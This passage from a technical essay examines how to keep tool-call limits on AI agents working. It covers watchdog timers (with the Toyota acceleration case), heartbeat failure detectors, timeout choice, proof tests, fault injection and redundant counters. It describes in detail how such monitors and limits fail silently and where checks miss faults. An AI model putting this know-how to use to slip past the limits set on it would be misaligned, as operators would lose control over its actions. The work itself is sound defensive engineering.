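| Something else intervened or the engine stalled, in some cases only after the driver moved a pedal | 8 |
| No detection in at least one vehicle test | 15 |

The watchdog covered one task, which ran every millisecond. Task X was one of eight tasks covered by a different safeguard, which acted only if the state of the brake pedal changed. A driver already pressing the brake when Task X died had to take their foot completely off the pedal before the safeguard would act. A message sent only after a count update has a similar weakness, because it gives no new information until the next event.

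Barr testified that Toyota had designed the watchdog mainly to detect an overloaded processor, according to an account by Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm critical of Toyota. A dead task uses no processor time, so it makes an overload less likely. EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware* adds that an overload could last up to 1.5 seconds before the watchdog acted. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 40 metres in that time.

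Koopman and Barr recommend that software reset the watchdog only after checking that every task is alive. For an action limit, the code that receives events, the code that saves the count and the code that compares it with the ceiling could each set a flag after completing a cycle of work:

```
every 30 seconds:
    if receiver_ok and storage_ok and comparison_ok:
        reset the watchdog
    set all three flags to false
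```

If any part stops, its flag stays false and the watchdog timer expires. The last line is essential because without it, a flag that a part set before it stopped would remain true. Each part also needs to wake up and check in even when there are no tool calls to process, or an idle agent would trigger the watchdog.

A watchdog has to be outside the system it watches. In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), Koopman explains this using fault containment regions, which are parts of a system whose faults can't spread beyond them. Within one region, a fault can corrupt both a calculation and the check on it. Citing an aerospace paper, he says that a computer's built-in tests might catch 19 faults in 20 but could never catch them all. A watchdog thread inside an agent's harness will probably stop if the harness hangs, so the watchdog should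 at least be a separate process.

### Toyota's position

Toyota denied that its cars had safety defects. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013), the company argued that drivers caused many cases of unintended acceleration by pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. Its lawyer suggested that Bookout had made this mistake. The plaintiffs pointed to a 150-foot skid mark as evidence that she had been braking.

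According to Koopman's summary, Toyota's software expert testified that no realistic fault in the throttle system explained the crash and that the system's safeguards would catch any realistic failure. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled hours later, before the jury could consider punitive damages. In a statement reproduced in Jalopnik's *Toyota Statement On Bookout Trial* (2013), the company said it strongly disagreed with the verdict.

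The dispute is partly about what counts as a realistic fault. Koopman uses general failure rates for computer chips to estimate that if one year's production of about 430,000 Camrys were each driven an hour a day, they would have about 31 dangerous hardware faults a year in each type of chip. A fault can therefore be very unlikely in one car and still occur every couple of weeks across the fleet. But this estimate doesn't show that such a fault occurred in Bookout's car. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the responsible defect with certainty, although he thought the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause. NASA engineers who investigated Toyota's throttle system in 2010 and 2011 found no electronic fault that explained the accidents, but Koopman says their report did not rule one out.

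The evidence about the watchdog is much stronger than the evidence about the crash. It comes from the source code and from vehicle tests, including some by Toyota's own expert. Neither of that expert's two claims contradicts the finding that a timer interrupt reset the watchdog. Barr also notes that the watchdog in Toyota's 2005 Prius was better, so a better design was already available to Toyota.

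### Windowed and question-and-answer watchdogs

A simple watchdog detects resets that come too late or not at all. A windowed watchdog also rejects resets that come too early. Suppose a program checks the action count every 60 seconds and then resets the watchdog. If a fault traps the program in a loop that includes the reset, the program might reset the watchdog thousands of times a second. A simple watchdog would accept this indefinitely, but a windowed watchdog that accepts resets only 50 to 70 seconds after the previous one would trigger on the first early reset.

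A windowed watchdog has to be reset on a regular schedule. Tool calls come at irregular intervals, so resetting the watchdog after each call would often raise false alarms. The watchdog is much better suited to a scheduled check of the counter.

A program could still send correctly timed resets without doing any useful work. A question-and-answer watchdog makes this less likely. It sends a changing question, often a number, and the program must compute the reply. A wrong or late reply counts as a fault.

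For an action counter, the watchdog could send the number 17. The counter program would save 17 in a test record, use its normal code to add one and save the result, then read the record back and reply with 18. If the code can't save new values, the reply will be missing or wrong. The watchdog would send a different number on the next check so an old reply doesn't pass.

The reply proves only that the code behind it works. If the test record is in a different database from the real count, the program could answer correctly while the real count is frozen. The test also needs to leave the agent's real count unchanged. Even a thorough test of counting doesn't show whether the harness will obey the order to stop.

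### Why a timeout can't be certain

A late heartbeat may mean that the sender has crashed, or only that the sender or the network is slow. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies this problem in networks of computers. It defines a failure detector as a component that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. The detector can be wrong about a process and can later remove it from the list.

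They judge failure detectors by two kinds of property:

- **Completeness** concerns missed crashes. Under strong completeness, every working process eventually suspects every crashed process permanently. Under weak completeness, at least one working process does.
- **Accuracy** concerns false suspicions. Under strong accuracy, no process comes under suspicion before it crashes. Under weak accuracy, at least one working process never comes under suspicion. Each also has an "eventual" version, which has to hold only from some point in time onward.

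A detector needs both kinds of property to be useful. It could catch every crash by suspecting every process all the time, or avoid all false alarms by never suspecting any.

Chandra and Toueg consider asynchronous systems, which have no upper limit on how long a message or a program step can take. If a monitor receives nothing for 30 seconds, the sender may have crashed, or it may be working and its next message will arrive after 31 seconds. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Waiting 60 seconds doesn't solve this, because a working sender's message could arrive after 61. If a system guaranteed that every heartbeat from a working sender would arrive within 15 seconds, a longer silence would show that the sender had failed, but ordinary networks and computers rarely offer such a guarantee.

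In the practical scheme the paper describes, each process regularly sends the others a message that it is alive. If a message doesn't arrive in time, the receiver suspects that the sender has failed. If one arrives later, the receiver withdraws the suspicion and lengthens its timeout for that sender. In a fully asynchronous system these mistakes could continue forever, but in many real systems the timeout eventually becomes long enough to prevent them. For an action limit, an operator would also need to cap the timeout, because a few long network outages could otherwise make the monitor very slow to detect a failed counter.

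Chandra and Toueg designed their algorithms so that mistakes by the failure detector can delay a decision but can't make processes reach conflicting decisions. An action limit can follow the same principle, in that a false alarm may interrupt the work but should never change the count of actions.

Their theory covers only crashes, in which a process stops running. A counter program that keeps running with its count stuck at 40 has not crashed, so a perfect failure detector would correctly leave it off the list. The monitor can detect this fault only from the contents of the heartbeats or from another record.

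### Choosing a timeout

Suppose the counter program sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. The program sends 2,880 heartbeats in an eight-hour run, and the monitor raises an alarm after k consecutive misses. The chance of losing k given heartbeats in a row is 0.01^k, so the expected number of false alarms in a run is about 2,880 × 0.01^k.

| Consecutive misses before an alarm | Longest delay after a crash | Average calls by the agent in that time | Expected false alarms |
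|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 0.7 | 29 per run |
| 2 | 20 seconds | 1.3 | 1 in 3.5 runs |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 2 | 1 in 350 runs |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 2.7 | 1 in 35,000 runs |

At 100 such runs a day, an operator would get a false alarm every three or four days with a threshold of three misses, but only about once a year with a threshold of four. Waiting the extra 10 seconds allows less than one more call on average, so four is the better choice here.

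The calculation assumes that losses are independent, but real losses often come together. If a network device restarts and blocks all messages for a minute, every threshold in the table produces a false alarm. A 90-second timeout would avoid this. The agent would make about six calls in that time, which is acceptable if it takes 40 minutes to get from 40 calls to 200, but a 90-second delay would make the timer useless for an engine controller.

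### Levels of suspicion

An ordinary failure detector outputs only yes or no, so everyone who relies on it must accept the same timeout. An accrual detector instead outputs a suspicion level that rises the longer a heartbeat is overdue. A dashboard could show a warning at a low level, while a program that phones an engineer at night could wait for a higher one.

A common version uses the gaps between recent heartbeats to estimate the probability that a working sender would be silent for this long. It reports the negative base-10 logarithm of that probability, so a level of 1 means a probability of 1 in 10, and a level of 3 means 1 in 1,000.

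Suppose gaps between heartbeats follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. After 13 seconds of silence, the probability of a gap at least that long is 0.00135 and the level is 2.9. After 15 seconds, the probability is about 1 in 3.5 million and the level is 6.5.

This precision can be misleading. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats, a working sender will appear silent for more than 15 seconds about once every 100 heartbeats, so the level should be about 2. The detector reports 6.5 because a normal distribution with this narrow spread doesn't account for lost messages. An operator should therefore compare the levels with actual silences before choosing one that wakes somebody.

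### Who watches the watchdog?

A monitor that watches a counter can also fail, so someone has to check it too. Toyota's engine computer had a second chip with its own software to check the main processor. Barr calls it the last line of defence against unintended acceleration, but Toyota didn't have a copy of its source code, and neither Toyota nor NASA had reviewed it. Some of the chip's checks also became useless when Task X stopped running, because the chip then had no information about what the driver wanted.

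Operators of servers often use an always-firing alert to check their monitoring systems. It works as follows:

1. An engineer writes an alert rule whose condition is always true, such as "1 is greater than 0".
2. The monitoring system evaluates this rule along with the real ones and sends a notification every few minutes by the same route as real alerts.
3. The notification goes to a service on separate computers, ideally run by another company.
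4. If the service receives no notification for a set time, such as 15 minutes, it contacts a person by a different route.

Nobody needs to see the notifications while they arrive normally. If they stop, an alarm goes off, because the monitoring system has stopped evaluating rules, can't send messages or has lost its network connection. If FirstEnergy's alarm software had produced such a signal in August 2003, an outside service with a 15-minute timeout could have phoned the control room by about 14:30, more than half an hour before the first major line shut down.

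The always-firing alert checks only the parts it shares with the real alerts. Its condition doesn't depend on the agent's count, so it keeps firing even if the counter freezes or someone enters the wrong threshold in the real rule. It can show that an alert about a stalled counter would reach someone, but triggering that alert requires a separate check, such as a heartbeat that carries the count.

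The outside service can also fail, and a watcher for it would need its own watcher. Two monitors can watch each other, which avoids an endless chain but misses a fault that stops both at once, such as a power cut in a shared building. A person can receive a daily message that all is well, but people easily overlook its absence.

The chain can reasonably end at a component whose failure would be obvious without another monitor. An outside service with thousands of customers is a good candidate, because many of them would notice a general outage. It is less reliable against a fault that affects only one customer, such as an expired account or an old phone number, so the operator still needs to check those details from time to time. A simple hardware timer is another, because it has few enough parts for engineers to test thoroughly. The chain can also end with a rule that stops the agent when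 heartbeats cease, because a dead monitor then interrupts the work and people notice.

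## How often will a dead limit be missed, and how should it be tested?

Heartbeats and other automatic checks can reveal some failures of an action limit within minutes. Other failures last until someone tests the limit or notices a run that it should have stopped. Chemical plants have the same problem with emergency valves, which can jam open years before anyone needs them to close. Engineers there use a formula to estimate what fraction of the time a protective system is dead, and use that estimate to decide how often to test it.

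### Dangerous undetected failures

The formula and its terms come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems. Engineers who follow it distinguish safe failures, which make a system act when it doesn't need to, from dangerous failures, which can prevent it from acting when it does. A counter that adds two for every call fails safely, because it stops the agent after 100 calls instead of 200. A counter that freezes at 40 fails dangerously, because it never reaches 200 and so never stops the agent.

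A dangerous failure is "undetected" if no automatic check reveals it. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that a system becomes more likely to contain such a failure over time, until someone finds and repairs it.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks reveal. Under the definition in Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, the rate of undetected dangerous failures equals the total rate of dangerous failures multiplied by (1 - coverage). If a limit fails dangerously ten times a year and coverage is 90%, one of those failures goes undetected.

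Engineers look for undetected failures with proof tests, which make the protective function operate. Testing an emergency valve means closing it, and testing an action limit means bringing an agent's run up to the limit and trying to exceed it.

### How long a limit stays dead

Suppose a limit fails silently r times per hour on average, and each failure, such as a broken hook, disables it for every run until an engineer repairs it. Suppose also that a proof test every T hours finds any failure, and that the repair is immediate.

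1. If rT is small, the chance of a failure between two tests is about rT.
2. The failure is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the interval. On average it happens midway, so the limit is dead for the remaining T/2 hours.
3. The expected dead time per interval is rT × T/2.
4. Dividing by the length of the interval, T, gives an average unavailability of rT/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, interpret this number both as the average share of time the system is dead and as the average probability that it can't respond when needed.

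If the limit fails silently once per 1,000 hours, r is 0.001. With a weekly test, T is 168 hours and the average unavailability is 0.001 × 168 / 2 = 0.084. A daily test reduces it to 0.001 × 24 / 2 = 0.012. If 20 runs a week would exceed the ceiling without the limit, about 1.7 of them get past the limit with weekly tests (20 × 0.084) and 0.24 with daily tests (20 × 0.012).

If automatic checks reveal 90% of the failures, the undetected rate falls to one per 10,000 hours, and all these figures fall by a factor of ten:

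| Proof test | Unavailability, no automatic checks | Unstopped runs per week | Unavailability, 90% coverage | Unstopped runs per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.084 | 1.7 | 0.0084 | 0.17 |
| Daily | 0.012 | 0.24 | 0.0012 | 0.024 |

The last two columns exclude the time taken to repair failures that the checks reveal. If the agents keep running during one-hour repairs, the detected failures add 0.0009 × 1 = 0.0009 to the unavailability. With daily tests, this raises the total from 0.0012 to 0.0021, so slow repairs can cancel much of the benefit of good monitoring. Lundteigen and Rausand omit repair time if the equipment is in a safe state during the repair, which here would mean pausing the agents.

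The weekly average of 1.7 escaped runs is also misleading, because the escapes are concentrated in a few weeks. In about five weeks out of six, the limit works and no run escapes, but in the other week it stops working and about ten runs escape before the test. When a test finds a dead limit, the operator therefore needs to review every run since the last successful test.

The formula is an approximation, which *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) applies where rT is below 0.1. In the weekly example, rT is 0.168. The exact expression, 1 - (1 - exp(-rT))/(rT), gives about 0.08 instead of 0.084, so the approximation errs slightly on the cautious side.

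The failure rate matters more, and one per 1,000 hours is only an illustration. Green and Bell estimate the rate by dividing the number of failures by the total operating time, but they recommend this only when there have been more than ten failures. A record without failures gives only an upper bound. If the rate were one per 1,000 hours, the chance of no failures in 3,000 hours would be exp(-3), or 5%. An operator whose tests have all passed over 18 weeks of continuous use, which is about 3,000 hours, can be fairly confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, but not that it is far below.

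### Tests that cover only part of a limit

The formula also assumes that a test can find every failure. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve that the plant can test fully only once every four years. With an invented failure rate of 0.016 per year, the valve's average unavailability is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032.

The plant then adds a test every three months that moves the valve partway. This test detects failures that occur at a rate of 0.009 per year, such as a valve that sticks open. It can't detect the other 0.007 per year, which includes a valve that moves but doesn't close fully. The unavailability falls to 0.015, of which 0.014 comes from the failures that the partial test misses. Even hourly partial tests could not bring the unavailability below 0.014.

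An action limit can fail unnoticed if its operator tests the counter often but rarely tests the stop command. Suppose faults in the stop command make up 10% of failures and no test covers them. With a total failure rate of 0.001 per hour, the chance that such a fault has appeared within a year is 1 - exp(-0.0001 × 8,760), or 58%.

### Software faults arrive with changes

Software doesn't fail at random like some electronic parts, which can reasonably be assumed to fail at a steady rate. IEC 61508 classifies all software failures as systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that software which fails on an input will always fail on it, but statistics still apply because the inputs can arrive at random. For example, a space in a folder's name may break a hook every time, but nobody knows when a user will next create such a folder. The same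 text treats changed software as a new item, so a long record of successful tests is weaker evidence after an update.

Data from other software suggests which moments are risky. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. Starting a service was one of the events needed to trigger 58% of the failures. A configuration change was needed for 23%, and most of those changes were valid, such as turning on a rarely used feature.

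The timing of a test can therefore matter more than the number of tests. Suppose an operator updates the harness every Monday, and each update has a 16.8% chance of disabling the limit, which gives the same average of one failure per 1,000 hours. If the operator runs the weekly test an hour after the update, the limit is dead for an average of 0.168 × 1/168 = 0.1% of the time. If the operator runs it just before the next update, the limit is dead for 16.8% of the time. With 20 runs a week that need stopping, the limit would miss an average of 0.02 runs a week in the first case and 3.4 in the second.

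An operator should test after every update, restart or change of settings, including changes to the model, tools or hooks. Daily tests are still useful because a provider may change its software without telling anyone, and because some faults appear only under unusual conditions.

Other faults stop the limit working only in certain runs, so testing more often doesn't reduce them. For example, a limit that checks for a count of exactly 200 fails only when a batch of calls jumps past that number. If this happens in 2% of the 20 runs a week that need stopping, the limit misses 0.4 runs a week whether the operator tests hourly or monthly. The operator has to find one test case that triggers the fault and then fix the code.

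### When the limit is needed every day

Average unavailability is meant for protective functions that are rarely needed. HSE, quoting the 2001 edition of IEC 61508, restricts the formula to functions needed at most once a year, but the action limit in the example is needed about 1,000 times a year.

HSE's rule of thumb is also to expect far fewer than one demand between tests, so that a test usually finds a failure before the limit is needed. The example has 20 demands between weekly tests and about three between daily ones. To reduce that to 0.1, the operator would have to test every 50 minutes.

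But when runs often exceed the limit, they can themselves reveal that it has failed. If someone checks every finished run against the 200-call limit, the first run to exceed it exposes the fault. Each failure then lets through one run instead of about ten, and with weekly tests, at most 0.17 runs a week go unstopped instead of 1.7. Without that check, an unstopped run can look like a long job.

For functions that are needed often, IEC 61508 uses the average number of dangerous failures per hour. It defines four safety integrity levels, and even the lowest requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The example limit fails 100 times as often as that maximum. Its unavailability figures, 0.084 and 0.012, fall in the range for the lowest level in the table for rarely needed functions, but an operator can't use them to claim a level because that table doesn't apply to a limit that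 is needed often.

An operator can still use the formula to compare test schedules. HSE recommends periodic tests for undetected faults and control over software changes, even for some plant systems that have no safety integrity level.

### One call too many

The basic proof test is a harmless run that tries to make one call more than the ceiling allows. For a limit of 200 calls, it could work like this:

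1. An engineer starts a run with the normal settings but replaces the model with a script that requests a fixed sequence of tool calls.
2. The script requests 201 calls, one at a time, to a tool that adds a line to a test file.
3. The engineer counts the lines in the file. There should be exactly 200, and the run should have ended.

The script makes the test cheap and repeatable, whereas a real model might stop after 50 calls. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a study of faults in agent software, similarly chose the model's proposed actions before its trials. The lines in the test file give a count that doesn't depend on the counter. If the file has only 100 lines, the limit has failed safely. This is still worth fixing, because people tend to turn off a limit that interrupts good work.

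The engineer has to decide before the test what counts as a pass. A harness that checks only between turns may allow a few calls past the limit, and LangChain's default setting blocks the extra call without ending the run. Green and Bell recommend writing down the expected action, the point at which it should happen, the tolerance and the expected response time.

They also recommend recording the result "as found" and "as left". An engineer who restarts the harness before the test may clear a fault that had disabled the limit all week, and the test would then pass. Testing before the restart shows whether the limit would have worked during the runs that have already finished.

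A lower ceiling makes the test faster but can hide faults. With a ceiling of 5, the test would never reveal a counter that can't go above 255, or one that resets when the conversation grows long. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a similar problem with time limits in the authors' own agent software. All 69 of their ready-made agent loops declared a time limit. The software validated and displayed the limit, but compared it with the elapsed time only between attempts, so one attempt with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300 before an unrelated default stopped it.

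All the tests had passed because they used a demonstration program that finished each attempt in about 0.4 seconds and never came near the limit. Fixing the check exposed a second fault, a limit that was much too short in 65 of the loops. It allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but the median turn by a real agent took 48 seconds. The tests had not shown this because nothing had enforced the limit during an attempt.

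Bhardwaj and colleagues now recommend asking about every limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" When they remove the fix from their code, a test with a 2-second limit runs for 60.1 seconds and fails. A developer can check an action limit the same way, by deleting the comparison with the ceiling in a copy of the code and running the tests. If they all still pass, none of them tests the limit.

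### Compaction, resumption, parallel calls and sub-agents

The basic test makes single calls in a short, uninterrupted run, but many of the known counting faults need something more:

| Situation | Test, with a limit of 200 calls | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Lower the compaction threshold so that it happens after call 120, then continue | The agent makes more than 80 further calls |
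| Resumption | Pause after call 150, save the state, restart the program and resume | The agent makes more than 50 further calls |
| Parallel calls | Request calls in batches of eight | The stored count is lower than the number of lines in the test file |
| Sub-agents (agents that the main agent starts for part of a job) | Make 100 calls from the main agent and 101 from a sub-agent | All 201 calls go ahead, although the operator meant the limit to cover both |

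Yuan and colleagues support forcing rare events in this way. About a quarter of the failures triggered by starting a service happened on long-running systems, because the service started only after some condition was met, such as a table growing large enough. A tester can expose such a failure quickly by starting the service on purpose.

In the same study, 77% of the failures needed more than one event, but 90% needed no more than three. Order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one. Testing the four situations in the table singly, in ordered pairs and in ordered triples would take 4, 12 and 24 tests, or 40 in total. With a scripted model and a harmless tool, a computer could probably run them all after every update.

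Faults that depend on timing are harder to catch. Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures always occurred once the right events happened in the right order, but faults caused by parallel operations interfering with one another were among the hardest to reproduce. The researchers had to add delays to the code to trigger them. A developer can test for lost updates in the same way, by inserting a short pause between reading the count and writing it back, so that parallel calls are almost certain to overlap.

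### Testing the code that handles errors

Yuan and colleagues studied 198 failures, of which 48 were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software reported an error that need not have been fatal, but other code handled it incorrectly. The same was true of 25% of the less serious failures.

Simple tests or code reviews could have prevented 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code ignored the error, shut down everything in response to too broad a class of errors, or contained a developer's note to finish it later. One such unfinished handler disrupted a cluster of 4,000 machines. In the other 23%, the fault was specific to the system, but any test that ran the faulty error-handling code would have exposed it.

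An action limit needs error-handling code as well, and it might look like this:

```
try:
    save(count)
except StorageError:
    log("could not save count")
```

If the disk is full, this code writes a message and lets the agent continue with the old count. A test should make every save fail and check that the agent still stops by call 200. Yuan and colleagues advise developers to work backwards like this from each piece of error-handling code, creating the conditions that make it run. For a counter, those conditions include a missing value, a hook that crashes and a reply the harness can't read. Several of the hook failures reported in Claude Code and Cursor were of these kinds.

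The percentages may not apply to agents. The five systems were mature databases and data-processing tools, and the sample included only failures that users had noticed and reported. A limit that fails silently would rarely appear in such a sample. The advice to test error-handling code is still sound, because successful runs seldom use that code.

### Breaking the counter on purpose

A proof test shows whether the limit works, but not whether anyone would notice if it stopped working between tests. To find that out, engineers use fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault and observing what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of systems in which agents exchange messages, notes that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for.

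Researchers already use fault injection on agents, but mostly to test how agents cope with bad tools or messages. *AgentCheck* (2026), for example, describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and changes their responses. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures how well agents perform when tools fail. To test a limit, an engineer has to break the counter instead:

- **Freeze it.** After call 40, discard every new value before the harness saves it.
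- **Reset it.** After call 120, set the stored count to zero.
- **Disconnect it.** After call 40, remove the hook or other code that reports calls to the counter.

In each case, the scripted run ends by itself after call 260, so the test is harmless even if no safeguard works. The engineer records whether the agent stopped and at which call, and whether an alarm reached a person and how long that took. An alarm on a dashboard that nobody was watching counts as not having reached anyone.

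The later the counter fails, the less time remains before the agent passes its limit. If the counter freezes at call 190 instead of call 40, that time falls from 40 minutes to two and a half. Reconciliation every minute, with an alarm after two failed checks, would leave about 30 seconds for someone to respond. Injecting faults at several points shows how late a failure can occur and still leave time to act.

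Repeated tests also give an estimate of diagnostic coverage. If the checks detect 18 of 20 different injected faults, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With weekly proof tests, 70% coverage corresponds to 0.5 unstopped runs a week and 97% to 0.05.

Even this range assumes that the injected faults resemble real ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged agents' work to test the automatic checks that determine whether the work is finished. After the researchers repaired the checks, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged results. The same checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of results damaged in new ways. An operator who fixes a monitor until it passes a set of fault-injection tests therefore needs new faults to measure its coverage.

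The monitors also need regular tests. The chipmaker Analog Devices discusses a machinery standard, IEC 62061, under which engineers can test the diagnostics every two years if they test the safety function itself every ten years.

### Tests that leave the limit off

Testing a limit can disable it. At Buncefield, the high-level switch stopped working if someone left its test lever in the wrong position. Instrumentation Tools' *Proof test intervals* warns plant engineers about a "forgotten bypass", a temporary override that nobody removes. An engineer testing an action limit might raise the ceiling, mute an alert or replace the real counter with a test version, and then forget to undo the change.

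If 1% of tests leave the limit dead until the next test, they add 0.01 to its average unavailability, regardless of the test interval. With daily tests, the total rises from 0.012 to 0.022, and even hourly tests could not bring it below 0.01.

Testing can also leave agents without a limit. If an hourly test turns off the limit for all agents for five minutes, the limit is off for 5/60, or 8.3%, of the time, about as much as with a weekly test that doesn't interrupt it. It is better to test in a separate run with its own count, while the limit stays on for the other agents. The separate run has to use the same code and settings as the real runs, and it can't reveal a fault that affects only the stored count of a run already in progress.

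If a test has to change a setting, the test program should change it back automatically, even after a crash. The engineer should finish with another short run that overrides nothing and tries to make call 201, because the harness may still be using the test value even when the setting shows "200 calls" again.

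## How much does a second counter help?

Frequent tests shorten the time a limit stays broken. A second counter can stop the agent while the first is broken. How much it helps depends on how many counters must agree before the agent stops, and on how often a single fault disables them all.

### Either, both or two of three

An operator with two counters can let either one stop the agent, or require both to agree. With three counters, the operator can require any two to agree. Engineers abbreviate these arrangements as 1oo2 ("one out of two"), 2oo2 and 2oo3.

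Suppose each counter fails silently once per 1,000 hours, as in the earlier example, and an engineer tests all of them once a week. Then rT is 0.168, and a single counter is dead 8.4% of the time on average. Lundteigen and Rausand give formulas for several counters that fail independently.

If either of two counters can stop the agent, the limit fails only when both counters have failed. At t hours after a test, each has failed with probability about rt, so both have failed with probability about (rt)². Averaged over the week, that probability is (rT)²/3, or 0.009.

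If both counters must agree, one dead counter prevents a stop. The unavailability doubles to rT, or 0.168, so this arrangement misses more runs than a single counter does.

If two of three counters must agree, the limit does not work while any two have failed. There are three possible pairs, each contributing (rT)²/3, so the total is 3 × (rT)²/3 = (rT)², or 0.028.

The figure of 0.009 is higher than 0.084 × 0.084 = 0.007 because both counters are most likely to be dead at the same time, just before the weekly test. Testing one counter on Monday morning and the other on Thursday evening reduces the average to about 5(rT)²/24, or 0.006, with the same number of tests.

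### The beta factor

These formulas are wrong if one fault can disable both counters. Engineers allow for this with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. With a beta factor of 10%, one in ten of a counter's failures also disables the other counter.

The safety consultancy exida adds the two parts separately. For two counters, either of which can stop the agent, the calculation is:

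1. Independent failures occur at 90% of the original rate, so they contribute (0.9 × 0.168)² / 3 = 0.0076.
2. Shared failures disable both counters at once, so the pair behaves like one counter with a tenth of the failure rate. They contribute 0.1 × 0.168 / 2 = 0.0084.
3. The total is 0.016.

The shared failures are a tenth of each counter's failures but more than half of the total. The last column of this table is again based on an assumed 20 runs a week that need stopping.

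| Beta factor | Unavailability, either of two | Part due to shared causes | Unstopped runs per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.009 | None | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.013 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 52% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.023 | 74% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.044 | 95% | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.084 | 100% | 1.7 |

A single counter tested daily has an unavailability of 0.012, which is lower than that of two counters tested weekly with a beta factor of 10%. Testing both counters daily reduces the figure to 0.0014, almost nine tenths of which comes from shared causes. With three counters, any one of which can stop the agent, the figure would barely change.

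Published examples can overstate the benefit of redundancy. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) shows unavailability falling from 0.033 to 0.0014 when a plant adds a second device, about a 24-fold improvement. These figures match the formula for fully independent devices. With a beta factor of 10%, unavailability would fall to about 0.0045, only a 7-fold improvement.

Field data suggest that even 10% may be optimistic for industrial equipment. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. It recommended beta factors of 11% to 20% for the main types of equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. The number of shared failures varied greatly between installations, and some had none for certain types of equipment. These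 values are not estimates for software counters, but they show how easily engineers can overestimate independence.

### False stops

A counter can also stop an agent that is within its limit, for instance by counting some calls twice. If either counter can stop the agent, each one's false stops interrupt the work. If two must agree, a single faulty counter can't stop the agent. The remaining false stops come mostly from shared causes, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*.

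The next table applies their formulas to counters that each cause a false stop once per 1,000 hours. It assumes that someone corrects a faulty counter within an hour and that the beta factor is 10% for both missed and false stops.

| Arrangement | Unavailability | Unstopped runs per week | False stops per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counter | 0.084 | 1.7 | 8.8 |
| Either of two | 0.016 | 0.32 | 16.6 |
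| Both of two | 0.160 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Two of three | 0.031 | 0.63 | 0.9 |

Requiring both counters to agree works slightly better when they share some faults than when they fail independently (0.160 against 0.168), a result exida calls counterintuitive. Losing either counter is enough to disable the limit, so a fault that disables both does no more harm than a fault that disables one, and sharing faults reduces the number of separate failures that can disable the limit.

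With these numbers, letting either of two counters stop the agent is the best choice for most operators. It stops about 70 runs a year that a single counter would miss and adds about 8 false stops. The second counter is less worthwhile if agents rarely exceed the limit or if interrupting them causes large losses. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that false alarms can make people lose confidence in a protective system.

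Requiring two of three counters to vote for a stop is a reasonable compromise, but only if someone notices when one counter wrongly votes to stop. That vote has no visible effect until a second counter also votes to stop. If nobody notices it until the weekly test, the expected number of false stops rises from 0.9 to about 4.5 a year.

### What two agent counters can share

Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. In one of their cases, several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. The root cause was probably air left in the hydraulic lines after an overhaul, and the coupling factor was the single hydraulic unit that powered the valves.

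For an agent, the root cause might be a space in the name of a project folder, and the coupling factor would be that both counters are hooks in that folder. Neither hook would start. Other pairs of counters share even more:

- Two counters in one process both stop when the process crashes.
- Two counters fed by one stream of events both miss any event that never enters the stream.
- Two counters that read the conversation history both lose calls when compaction shortens it.

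Each of these pairs works almost like a single counter, although a dashboard would show two active limits. With a beta factor of 90%, the second counter reduces the unavailability only from 0.084 to 0.076, which prevents about one unstopped run every six weeks.

The two counters may also use the same command to stop the harness. A fault in that command would then disable both, even if they count independently. In an earlier example, 10% of a limit's failures came from the stop command, which alone would give the pair a beta factor of 10%.

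People can also be a coupling factor. One engineer may enter the same wrong ceiling twice, or mute both alarms before a test and forget to restore them. At Buncefield, poor management of maintenance affected both the gauge and its backup switch.

A less reliable backup can therefore be better than a second copy of a good counter. Suppose the backup fails twice as often as the first counter but shares no causes of failure with it. Lundteigen and Rausand's formula for unequal components gives an unavailability of 0.168 × 0.336 / 3 = 0.019, compared with 0.023 for two copies of the first counter with a beta factor of 20%.

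### Where to put the second counter

The first counter is usually in the harness. A second can go in a gateway, a separate server that forwards the agent's calls to outside services. The operator can also use a spending cap set with the model's provider, or operating system quotas on the computer where the agent runs.

| Place | What it counts | What it can miss | What it may share with the harness | How it stops the agent |
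|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool calls or turns | Work inside a script, tools that the provider runs | – | Ends the loop |
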